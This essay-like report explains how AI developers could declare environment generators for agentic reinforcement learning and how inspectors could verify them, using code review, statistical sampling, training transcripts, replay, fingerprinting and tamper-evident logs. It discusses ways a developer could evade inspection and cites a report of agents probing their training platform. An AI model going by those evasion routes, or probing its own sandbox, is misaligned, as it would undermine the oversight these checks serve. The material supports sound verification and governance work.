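The form doesn't mention environments and suits datasets better. Li and colleagues write in their survey of agentic environments that an environment, unlike a dataset, can adjust to the model's performance as the model learns. A language model that grades attempts probably counts as a source of synthetic data, since the European Commission gives AI feedback through reinforcement learning as an example. It is less clear whether GPT-5 counts when it writes an environment's code, because the model in training learns from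 its own actions inside that code. The Absolute Zero Reasoner writes its own tasks, so there is no "other" model to name.

The Commission wrote the form mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, and designed it to protect trade secrets. A confidential declaration to an inspector could include much more detail. But the form establishes that a government can require companies to name the source of generated data instead of listing every item, and can enforce this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

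### Four generators

The full declaration works best for a procedural generator. With the maze program's code, settings, seeds and number of puzzles, an inspector can produce every task before training starts. For XLand, the developer would also have to declare the weights of the other players.

A frozen language model that writes environments is harder to inspect, because nobody can read billions of weights and work out what code they will produce. But if its prompts also stay fixed, the environments it writes for an inspector before the run are typical of those it will write halfway through, so the inspector can learn in advance what kinds of environments it tends to write.

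The condition about prompts is often not met. In TRACE, for example, the prompt includes failed attempts by the model being trained. The developer can declare the wording around those attempts in advance, but not the attempts themselves.

TRACE makes up for this because its language model writes procedural generators instead of single tasks. Kang and colleagues needed only two to four of these programs for each model, one per missing skill. A developer could therefore file two declarations. The first would cover the language model and its prompt. The second would cover the finished programs and be filed before any reinforcement learning on them begins. After the second, the inspector is in the same position as with the maze program and has only a few programs to read.

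For a curriculum, the declaration includes the rule that selects tasks, so the two invented developers who filed the same line for RandomWorld would now file different declarations. An inspector could tell from developer B's rule that training would move toward long tasks, but not how far, because that depends on how fast the model learns.

A ceiling in the rule would make this firmer. A developer could declare, for instance, that no more than 5% of tasks will ever need more than ten tool calls, and that limit would hold however the model performed. The ceiling should be easy to build, because in the experiment where Qwen set its own puzzles, a program already corrected the model's choices whenever they fell outside the permitted range.

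A co-trained task proposer is the worst case. Its weights change after every round:

φₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, Tₜ, Sₜ)

- φₜ stands for the proposer's weights in round t.
- Tₜ is the set of tasks it proposed in that round, and Sₜ is how the solver scored on them.
- U is the update rule, which combines the reward formula with the training algorithm.

A developer can declare φ₀, the starting weights, and U, which specifies where the proposer starts and how it will change. Everything after the first round also depends on tasks and scores that don't exist yet, so the declaration doesn't determine what the proposer will become.

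The hypothetical version of Absolute Zero with a computer terminal shows how far apart two runs can end up. The proposer earns 1 − s when the solver succeeds in a share s of eight attempts, and nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds. If the starting model can repair a broken server 25% of the time and break into another machine 2% of the time, a repair task earns the proposer 0.65 on average. A break-in task earns 0.13, because all eight attempts usually fail. Training therefore pushes the proposer towards repairs.

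After a few hundred rounds, practice might make the model good enough with a terminal to succeed at 90% of repairs and 25% of break-ins. The average rewards would then be 0.10 and 0.65, and the same formula would push the proposer towards break-ins. In a second run, the skill might not carry over to break-ins, and they would vanish from the proposals. Both runs have the same declaration. By testing the starting model, an inspector could predict the early push towards repairs, but not whether the later push towards break-ins would come.

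### What a generator can produce and what it usually produces

The maze program can only produce mazes. Some mazes are much more common than others, but an inspector who knows the rules for building them can tell that no setting or seed will produce a task about email.

A language model has no such boundary. It writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 20,000 tokens, roughly the length of one Agent World Model environment. Practically every environment of that size that a person could write is among them, including one that rewards breaking into a bank. Developers often drop the least likely tokens, which makes the set smaller, but nobody could describe the set that remains.

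So what a language model could possibly write is much the same for every model and every prompt, but what it usually writes varies with both. Asked for a holiday-rental service, GPT-5 will nearly always write one. The prompts and filters in a declaration help an inspector judge what the model usually writes, and a sample of the output helps more.

The number of tasks also matters. If a generator writes a forbidden environment once in 10,000 times, a run that uses a million of its environments will include about 100 forbidden ones.

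Training a proposer hardly affects what it can write. In principle, the Absolute Zero Reasoner could have written its hardest late puzzles in the first round, but training made such puzzles common. An inspector who wants to know how broad a developer's training was needs to know what was common, so declaring a co-trained generator is least useful for that purpose. If an agreement bans something outright, the inspector needs to know that it can't happen. The language model's weights can't guarantee that, so any guarantee has to come from the code around the model.

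### What reading the code can prove

Reading code can establish facts about every task at once, which running it can't. An inspector who reads the maze program can confirm that the model replies with a list of moves, that the grader gives 1 only if those moves reach the gem, and that no line of the program opens a network connection. These facts hold for every seed, including untested ones.

Declaring the generator works because the inspector has one particular program to read. Rice's theorem limits what anyone can do with programs in general. Under the theorem, no method can correctly tell for every program whether it will behave in a certain way, unless all programs behave that way or none do.

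*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which carries over to environments like this:

1. Suppose an inspector has a perfect checker, which can examine any environment and tell whether it ever rewards a break-in.
2. Take any other program, X, and ask whether it will ever finish or will run for ever.
3. Write an environment that begins by running X. Only if X finishes does the environment go on to offer a break-in task and reward success.
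4. This environment rewards a break-in exactly when X finishes. The checker could therefore tell us whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The theorem still allows proofs about specific programs. It also allows a cautious checker that rejects every environment it can't clear, so it never passes a bad one but will reject some good ones. The theorem is a practical obstacle when the inspector can't control which programs arrive, as when a language model writes a thousand environments of 2,000 lines each.

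Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make a related argument about AI models. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary model, but point out that engineers could build models from a limited set of operations already proven safe. They would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. The equivalent for environments is to restrict what the generator may build, so that the inspector never has to judge an arbitrary program.

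### A generator that only fills in blanks

Consider a developer who declares a generator of look-up tasks. People write the software that runs every task, here called the runner, and it never changes:

- The model has four tools. It can search a table, read a row, do arithmetic on two numbers, and submit an answer.
- An attempt ends after six actions.
- The computer has no network connection, and the runner erases everything after each attempt.
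- The score is 1 if the submitted answer matches the stored one, and 0 otherwise.

The generator supplies a table of up to 1,000 rows, a question and the correct answer. The runner treats all three as data and never executes them.

An inspector would need to read perhaps a few hundred lines of code. From these, the inspector can prove that no attempt lasts longer than six actions, that the model can't alter a record or contact another computer, and that only a matching answer earns reward. The proof covers every table and question, whether they were written by GPT-5, by a proposer in its four-hundredth round, or by an engineer trying to cheat. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the inspector is proving properties of one known program, and the generated part contains no programs.

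Small changes would undo this. If the arithmetic tool accepted Python, a single action could contain a whole program. If the runner kept files between attempts, the developer could split a 120-step project into 20 attempts of six steps. If the generator supplied its own grading code, the inspector would again have to judge arbitrary programs. The list of tools also has to limit what the model can actually do. Self-play SWE-RL gives its model only two tools, but one of them is Bash, which can run any command.

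The proof also doesn't restrict the subject matter. The runner would allow a table of a company's servers and their known security flaws, with a question about which server to attack first. An inspector who cares about subjects would still have to read questions. Under the working definition, six actions towards a goal are enough to make an environment agentic, so an agreement that banned agentic environments outright would need a cap of one reply.

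ClawEnvKit partly follows this design. Li and colleagues observe that an agent handling emails faces a practically infinite number of situations, while its environment is finite, since the environment's state is just the contents of a few small databases. They therefore define an environment by its task, tools and scoring. The scoring rules can use only 15 types of check, which an inspector could read once. Each task runs without internet access, and any forbidden action reduces the whole score to zero. But one of the 15 types is a language model's opinion, and the list of tools isn't closed, because the generator can write a new imitation service when a task needs one. A developer could close the list by switching that feature off.

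TRACE is further away. Its generated environments keep the original tools' names and input formats, and attempts end after a set number of steps. But the generating agent writes the code that determines what each tool does and what earns reward, so an inspector can know how to call a tool named "update settings" without knowing what it updates.

### Families of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has used fixed structures with blanks since it came into force in 1997. Its three schedules list chemicals that members must declare and that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitor. Many entries describe a family of chemicals that share a molecular core and have some positions that only certain groups of atoms may fill.

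The schedule's first entry includes the nerve agents sarin and soman. One position in the molecule can hold a chain or ring of up to ten carbon atoms, with their hydrogen, and another can hold any one of four small groups. According to *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023), this entry alone covers over two million chemicals, including some that nobody has ever made. Every combination counts as listed unless the schedule exempts it (OPCW, *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents*, 2024). The exemptions are individual chemicals, such as fonofos (OPCW, *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals*, 2019).

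Very few of these chemicals appear in practice. The *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023.

The alternative is to list chemicals one at a time, as the Australia Group does. The group, made up of 42 countries and the European Union, coordinates export controls, and its list of ingredients for chemical weapons has 89 entries. The list includes the ingredient for the nerve agent VX but not a close relative that can be used to make two similar agents, VM and VR. Syria declared 25 tons of that relative when it joined the treaty in 2013. A developer facing a list of banned environments could similarly train in the nearest one that isn't on it.

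Lists of families can have gaps too. In March 2018, someone tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent whose core didn't match any family in the schedules. Members agreed on new entries in November 2019, and Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedules* gives 7 June 2020 as the date they took effect, 27 months after the attack. The treaty already prohibited the attack, because the schedules only support inspection and don't define what a chemical weapon is. An agreement on AI agents would also need a general ban that applies even when a new kind of environment falls outside every existing description.

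Broadening a chemical family widens the range of chemicals that inspectors should worry about, but broadening a generator's declaration commits the developer to less, because the declaration describes what the developer will do.

Families are also hard to use. Costanzi and colleagues note that a customs officer without training in chemistry can't tell whether a substance belongs to one, and they have built a prototype database that can tell from the substance's structure in seconds. Membership is easier to check in software, since the look-up runner automatically rejects any task that doesn't fit the blanks.

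### What the limits would cost

No published experiment seems to compare models trained with and without such limits, so any estimate of their drawbacks is a guess based on systems built for other purposes.

Some useful training fits inside tight limits. The Absolute Zero Reasoner answered every task in one reply without tools, but still gained 15 points in maths. Most of Reasoning Gym's problems would also fit within such limits. RandomWorld's tasks need between two and eight calls, so a cap of six actions would exclude only the longest.

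The methods that made models better at longer tasks would not fit. CodeGym's tasks take 44 steps on average. Each of Agent World Model's environments has about 35 tools of its own. Self-play SWE-RL depends on a command line, and any training that teaches a model to fix bugs in large software projects probably does too.

Removing the network is likely to be the least burdensome limit, since ClawEnvKit already works without it and OpenAI recommends training without live internet access. The cap on actions and the closed tool list would be far more burdensome, partly by design, since a tool-only rule is meant to stop models from learning to carry out long projects. But a model that has never practised running code to check its arithmetic, or reading more than a few documents before it answers, is also a worse tool. A regulator could allow 20 actions and a Python tool with no network. The inspector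 could still prove that training never touched the outside world, but could prove little about what the model learned to do inside the container.

### When the generator is itself a general AI system

The obvious objection to declaring the generator is that the most useful generators are general AI systems. A frontier model can write any environment that a good programmer can, so declaring it as the source gives little information about which environments a developer has generated.

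As far as the weights go, the complaint is correct. But the developer would also have to file its prompts and filters. A developer who wants environments about breaking into computers has to ask for them somehow, and must then either file the prompt or file a false one, which a leaked email could expose. If the developer rents another company's model, that company may also have logs of what the developer asked for. (This doesn't help with models like DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download and run privately.)

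The generator's intelligence also doesn't affect limits that the runner enforces. Even a highly capable model can't write a table that gives the solver a seventh action unless the runner has a security flaw. That risk is worth taking seriously because Avalon-M1-Mini's agents probed the underlying platform in 25 environments, and it is a good reason to keep the runner short.

Under a tool-only agreement, a developer that declared a general generator would also face questions about the generator itself. TRACE's coding agent writes an environment, tests it with at least 100 rollouts and checks the results, so it could fairly be described as an autonomous agent doing AI research. A developer that had promised to build only tools would have to explain where it got such an agent. The agreement might exempt models that already existed, but the inspector would still learn that such a system was helping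 to train the next model.

The complaint is strongest when both the generator and the interface are general. If the prompt is "write varied and challenging tasks for a computer terminal", the filters only remove tasks that crash, and the model can run any command, then the declaration can be accurate and the training could still have been about almost anything. The parties to an agreement could reasonably refuse to accept such a declaration in place of a record of the tasks.

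## Checking that a declared generator was the one used

A developer can honestly declare its generator and still train on something else. An inspector therefore has to check whether the generator's tasks are of the permitted kind and whether the training run used only that generator. Statistics can settle much of the first question. The second is harder, and most published methods for answering it deal with training on a fixed dataset. Nobody seems to have published a check for a generator of environments, so applying these methods to one involves some guesswork.

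### Sampling the tasks

Suppose a developer promises that its generator, a frozen language model with fixed prompts, writes no agentic tasks. The inspector runs the generator many times and reviews every task. If a share p of its tasks are agentic, one draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

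| Share of tasks that are agentic | 300 draws | 3,000 draws | 30,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

At ClawEnvKit's price of 8 cents each, 3,000 tasks would cost $240 to generate. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 250 hours.

If none of the 3,000 is agentic, the inspector can work out how common agentic tasks might still be. Setting (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 0.1%. If the true share were higher than that, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time, which is why statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of draws.)

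In a run of ten million tasks, 0.1% is 10,000 agentic tasks, about three times as many as the Agent World Model experiments used. They would presumably teach a model less when mixed with ten million harmless tasks than on their own, but no experiment shows how much less. To lower the bound to one task in ten million, the inspector would need about 30 million clean draws, three times the number of tasks in the run.

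The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every agentic task. A reviewer who spots 80% of them can conclude only that the share is below about 0.125%. This matters if language models do the reading, since they can miss some.

Sampling is necessary only for properties that the code around the tasks doesn't guarantee, such as the subject of a task.

### Kinds of task that the sample missed

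Suppose the inspector sorts the 3,000 tasks into kinds, such as booking a flight or correcting a spreadsheet, and 200 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses this number to estimate how often the generator will produce something new. The chance that the next task is of a kind missing from the sample is roughly

(kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of draws) = 200 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 6.7%

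This is because we can treat a task picked at random from the sample as the next draw. Its kind is missing from the other 2,999 tasks only if that kind appeared once in the sample, which is true of 200 of the 3,000 tasks.

In a run of ten million tasks, about 670,000 would then be of kinds the inspector never saw. This is compatible with the 0.1% bound, because any agentic task in the sample would have counted as a find, whatever its kind. At most about 10,000 of those 670,000 tasks should be agentic.

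The Good–Turing estimate therefore adds little when the rule is a flat ban on agentic tasks. It is more useful when a rule limits the breadth of training or when an inspector approves each kind of task separately. In the example, 6.7% of the training would be on kinds of task that nobody had approved.

The estimate depends on how finely the inspector divides the sample into categories. An inspector who groups all bookings together will find fewer categories that appear only once than one who separates flights from hotels, so the parties would have to agree on the categories before drawing the sample.

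### When the generator changes

Both calculations assume that the generator produces each kind of task with the same probability throughout the run. A frozen generator with fixed settings or prompts meets this condition, but a co-trained proposer doesn't.

Suppose a proposer writes a break-in task once in 100,000 attempts at the start of training. A sample of 3,000 attempts has about a 3% chance of including one. If training doubles the rate every 50 rounds, the rate rises about a thousandfold over 500 rounds, to 1 in 100. A clean sample from the start, though accurate then, would be useless for judging the proposer at the end. The growth rate is invented, but the earlier arithmetic for server repairs and break-ins shows how a reward formula can lead a proposer to write more break-in tasks.

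The bounds can also lapse when the generator's weights stay fixed but its prompts change, as they do in TRACE.

The inspector could draw a new sample from each of ten checkpoints. For 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once, the bound at each checkpoint would have to rise from 0.1% to about 0.18%. The samples would also give no direct evidence about the rounds between checkpoints. For the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the inspector would need the store of past tasks as well as the weights.

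A running record makes the statistics easier. When training ends, the record is a fixed set of tasks, so a random sample of 3,000 gives the 0.1% bound for the whole run, however much the generator changed. This bound is reliable only if the record is complete and accurate.

### Training transcripts

The method for checking what a model trained on comes from research on monitoring AI chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that built-in software copy the model weights in the chips' memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a sample of the chips, and the developer would have to explain each copy with a **training transcript**, which contains the run's settings, the training data in order, and the checkpoints saved during the run.

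A transcript would let an inspector enforce rules about the content of training as well as its size. For example, Shavit writes that an inspector could learn what share of training steps used reinforcement learning.

The number of chips to inspect can be calculated in much the same way as the number of tasks to sample. Shavit calculates that with ten million chips in the world, inspectors would need 2.4 million inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For a run 400 times larger, they would need about 6,000 to have the same chance.

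The inspector then has to decide whether a transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit borrows a less demanding method from earlier work on proving who owns a model. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one in each pair, and trains on the data listed for that stretch. If the transcript is true, the result should be close to the later checkpoint.

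Shavit also suggests that the developer commit to its data and settings before training by logging a **hash** of them. A hash is a short number that changes whenever the file does, and nobody can work out the file from it. Shavit admits that it isn't obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the developer can't know the data ahead of time.

### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) turned part of this proposal into tests they could run. They define a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector which data produced a set of weights. Their own procedure uses three main tools.

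The most reliable tool is to repeat the training from one declared checkpoint to the next. The inspector measures how far the repeat ends from the later checkpoint, as a fraction of the distance the weights moved in the original training. If the weights moved 10 units and the repeat ends 0.3 units away, the error is 3%. Some error is normal because hardware introduces small random differences, so the inspector compares it with the error from repeating correctly declared training.

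Another tool, which needs less computation, relies on a model fitting text unusually well just after training on it. The inspector measures this fit at successive checkpoints. If the developer has reported the data truthfully, the fit to each piece of text should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a 124-million-weight GPT-2 that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in models of up to a billion weights that another group had trained.

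The remaining tool fixes the order of the training data. The developer calculates a seed from the hashes of all the data, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one item changes the whole order, so the inspector can test whether the checkpoints match the order the declared dataset requires.

When each stretch contains 1% of the data, the tests of fit and order take 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Retraining takes additional compute.

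In the experiment that matters for an inventory, Choi and colleagues secretly added data. The test of fit didn't detect this, for the same reason that checking ten declared environments can't reveal an eleventh. Retraining did reveal the addition, even when it was only 5% extra data in one of 18 stretches. But they say their methods can't detect a modest addition confined to a few stretches.

Choi and colleagues also say that the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or to models that train together, because the data isn't known in advance. But they describe an extension for a developer who receives datasets one at a time and trains on each before seeing the next. Each dataset gets its own seed, and the method works if each dataset is large enough. This resembles an environment generator that works in large batches, although they don't make the connection.

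### Data that the model makes during training

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas in what they call partial re-execution with constraints. An inspector repeats randomly chosen parts of the work, both stretches of training and individual model outputs. The constraints are conditions that are hard to meet with a false account, such as random starting weights, random data order and a limit on the computing left over to produce one. Baker and colleagues say it's unclear which constraints would be enough.

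They agree that a random data order doesn't work when the model's own behaviour produces the data, and they add that it works only to a limited extent when a curriculum fixes the order. Instead, they suggest that the developer trace a random sample of the generated data by providing the program that made it.

| Method | What the inspector checks | Data that the model makes during training |
|---|---|---|
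| Shavit | Stretches of training, against data that the developer committed to beforehand | No obvious way to commit to it |
| Choi and colleagues | Stretches of training, the model's fit to recent data, and data order | Outside the method |
| Baker and colleagues | Random stretches of training and random outputs, plus constraints | The developer traces it to the program that made it |

Tracing suits a declared generator well, since the developer has already filed the program. But Baker and colleagues point out that someone could design the program itself to produce harmful data, so an inspector would also need to audit it by reading the code and sampling the tasks. The inspector would learn little about the run from this audit without confirming that the run used the declared generator.

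To verify a round of Absolute Zero training, an inspector would have to repeat the proposals, attempts, scoring and weight update, or check a saved copy of each result. Other researchers have worked on each of these steps, but apparently nobody has combined them for a generator that trains along with the model.

### Assigning tasks by seed

If a developer chooses the seeds, the tasks in the run may differ from the tasks that the generator usually produces. The parties can avoid this by fixing the seeds after the generator:

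1. The developer calculates a hash of the full declaration, including code, prompts and weights, and gives it to the inspector.
2. The inspector picks a random number.
3. The training software calculates all the seeds for the run from the hash and the number.

The developer has then chosen a generator without knowing the seeds. The tasks in the run should look like a random sample, and the inspector can recalculate the seed for any of them.

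*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a related scheme for fine-tuning a model on a fixed dataset. The developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and the run description, along with a seed that determines the random choice of examples. A cryptographic proof then shows that the training followed these commitments. In a private mode, the seed stays hidden.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion weights, assigning tasks by seed among untrusted computers. Anyone could volunteer a computer to produce rollouts, while the company Prime Intellect updated the weights on its own central computers.

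A volunteer who could choose the questions might pick easy ones. The software therefore calculated a seed for each submission:

seed = machine's address × training step + number of submissions so far in that step

A machine with address 7 that had already made three submissions in step 120 would get seed 843. (Real addresses are much longer.) The checking software recalculated the seed, repeated the random choice of questions, and confirmed that the machine had answered those questions.

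In INTELLECT-2, the developer was checking its volunteers. The developer chose the pool of questions, sent out the weights and performed the updates, which are the parts an inspector would want to check. The questions were also simple ones in mathematics and Python programming. Jaghouar and colleagues say that harder coding tasks, such as those that need file access, would require stronger isolation. Still, the run shows that assigning tasks by seed can work during live reinforcement learning on many different machines.

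### Outputs that don't repeat

Unlike the maze program, a language model may produce different text each time it runs with the same seed and prompt. One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in whatever order they become ready, so the totals can differ slightly between runs. If two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model writes, and then everything after it may change too.

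Baker and colleagues list six causes and a remedy for each.

| Why the output can change | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software picks each token at random | Save the random seeds |
| Some models process a text differently depending on which other texts are in the same batch | Repeat the whole batch |
| Rounding depends on the order of addition | Use whole-number arithmetic, or a system that fixes the order |
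| Numbers can exceed the largest value that the chip can store | Let them wrap round, like the hours on a clock |
| Two computers use different rounding procedures | Agree on one procedure |
| Hardware occasionally makes an error | Repeat the calculation when results disagree |

They conclude that exact repetition is feasible, even for large systems, and cite Google DeepMind, which trained its first Gemini models on fully repeatable infrastructure. Agentic rollouts would probably be harder to repeat than single replies, because some tools respond more slowly than others and the batches therefore depend on timing. The developer would have to log which texts the chips processed together.

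A developer can avoid much of this by saving the model's outputs and repeating only what ordinary programs do with them. Two recent papers take this approach. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) reports that anyone can regenerate its test material from a seed and a generator with a recorded hash, but the researchers had to archive 5.6 gigabytes of raw model responses. *CausalVerify* (2026) didn't regenerate its model outputs because the model providers would not return the same text. But when the researchers reran 700 saved scripts that models had written, every script succeeded or failed as it had before. Of the 426 that worked, 425 gave the same numerical result, and the other used random numbers without a fixed seed.

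The same approach can check scores in reinforcement learning. Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss (2022), in *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, saved only the starting configuration of each game and the agent's actions, then replayed the game to recover everything else. For the Atari game Pong, this cut the saved data from 94 gigabytes to 8 megabytes. Replaying took 0.7% to 22% of the original training time, depending on the game. All environments replayed perfectly except a simulated two-legged walker, where rounding errors changed 5 replays in 100.

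An inspector could replay the locked-maze puzzles or Absolute Zero's Python programs in the same way. But a language model's verdict can change if it judges the same attempt twice, so the developer would have to save each verdict.

### Checking a saved output against the declared model

A saved output doesn't show which model wrote it. An inspector needs to know this for rollouts, and also for environments when the declared generator is a language model. *INTELLECT-2* used a method called TOPLOC to check its volunteers. Each volunteer's machine calculates a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state after every 32 tokens it generates. A trusted computer then runs the finished text through the declared model and compares the fingerprints.

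Checking a text is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the computer can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. Making the fingerprints slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1%.

*TOPLOC* (2025) reports that the method tolerates the small differences between chips. In the paper's own tests, the method caught every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Matching fingerprints establish that the declared model processed the text. Jaghouar and colleagues also checked whether the model would plausibly have chosen those words, and whether each answer had ended properly.

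The same method might show that a stored environment came from the declared language model and prompt, without regenerating it. The inspector would need the generator's weights, or access to a trusted computer that holds them.

The inspector would also need the checkpoint that produced each rollout. INTELLECT-2's machines kept producing rollouts while the central computers updated the weights, and the servers that distributed the weights kept only the last five checkpoints. A full Absolute Zero run on a model with seven billion weights produces 500 checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, these take up about 7 terabytes and would cost around $140 a month to store. Storing as many checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights would cost about $20,000 a month. The training algorithm's working data would add to this.

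### Repeating the weight updates

Once a round's rollouts and scores exist, they are a fixed dataset for that round's update. An inspector could therefore repeat the update much as they would repeat a step of ordinary training on text, and methods for that have improved.

*OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, presents a model whose every training step anyone can repeat bit for bit on a single ordinary machine of a different type from the originals. Gensyn did this by fixing the order in which chips add numbers, data is processed, and machines combine their results. It published the data, all the checkpoints and the software for checking them. The run was ordinary pretraining on a fixed dataset, so it avoided the problem of data that depends on the model.

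When repeated runs differ slightly even with an accurate record, the inspector has to allow some error, and a small undeclared addition might fall within it. Exact repetition would remove this weakness in the retraining test, because any difference would then be evidence that the record is wrong.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a method that gives the developer more of the work. The developer records fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training, and the inspector occasionally challenges the developer to replay part of the run. The chance of rejecting a false run grows with the number of challenges. If one challenge would catch it half the time, ten independent ones would catch it 99.9% of the time. They also say that an inspector can check exactly whether the training included a given piece of data. They tested the method on language models with 100 million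 to 2 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have.

Spot checks are less likely to catch undeclared training in a few rounds than throughout a run. Suppose a run has 500 rounds, the developer trained on an undeclared environment in five of them, and the inspector repeats 50 at random. Each of the five has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the inspector has about a 41% chance of repeating at least one. If the developer had used the environment in half of all rounds, the inspector would be almost certain to repeat at least one of those rounds.

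Repeating every update might be practical in reinforcement learning, because producing rollouts took most of the computing in INTELLECT-2, and an inspector who starts from saved rollouts doesn't have to produce them again. The inspector could then check a sample of the rollouts. The inspector would still need enough suitable chips to keep up with the developer, in a place where the developer was willing to bring its weights. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster for this, a set of computers that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection.

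### What a tamper-evident log certifies

All these checks depend on saved files, so the inspector needs to know that nobody has altered them. A tamper-evident log makes alterations detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and correcting entry 41 breaks the match with entry 42, and so on.

The log protects the inspector only if someone other than the developer holds some of the hashes. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which uses hashes to track training runs, states that its hashes reveal changes to a file when the recorded hash is trustworthy, but prove nothing against an operator who controls both the file and the hash. A developer could send the inspector the latest hash after every round, which would commit the developer to the log's contents up to that point without revealing them.

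Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested how much such a log can show. Liu trained small agents on two control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart, and kept a chained log of every action. A program then replayed the recorded actions in the same version of the environment and confirmed that the results matched.

According to Liu, these checks certify that the record matches what happened in the environment. They don't recover the weights during training, the weight updates, or the state of the random-number generator, and they can't establish that whoever made the record was honest. For a generator, a chained log would show that a particular environment was in the record by round 212 and that the recorded actions earned the recorded score. Confirming that round 212's weight update used that score would require repeating the update.

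Liu also found that a sound record is a poor guide to what an agent has learned. Liu summarised each agent's behaviour as rules of the form "in this situation, take this action". Agents trained separately on the same task shared many rules, but in new situations they chose the same action only about as often as expected by chance. The experiment was small, with eight agents per task on one type of hardware, and Liu didn't test whether the logs replay correctly on other machines.

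### Training outside the record

Even a perfect check of the declared run does not cover training before or after it. The model could have trained in other environments before the run began. Shavit proposes requiring every transcript to begin from random weights that a known program produced from a short seed. The transcript for a reinforcement-learning run would then also have to cover the text training and any earlier rounds of reinforcement learning.

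The inspector also has to know that the model the developer uses or sells is the one at the end of the transcript. One of Baker and colleagues' constraints is that any model in large-scale use should have a declared training history. The inspector could compare the hash of the weights in use with the hash of the final checkpoint. If the developer trained the model further after the declared run, the hashes wouldn't match.

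A developer could also train a separate model and never mention it. Shavit acknowledges that publishing the transcript of one run doesn't prove that a company has no other runs. Accounting for chips would probably expose only a large undisclosed run.

Baker and colleagues suggest using employees' knowledge to help fill such gaps. An engineer would read the parts of a declaration that concern their own work and could report anything that didn't match. They would read it on a computer that representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. Someone who had spent three months building a simulated office would notice if it were missing from the declaration, without needing to understand hashes.
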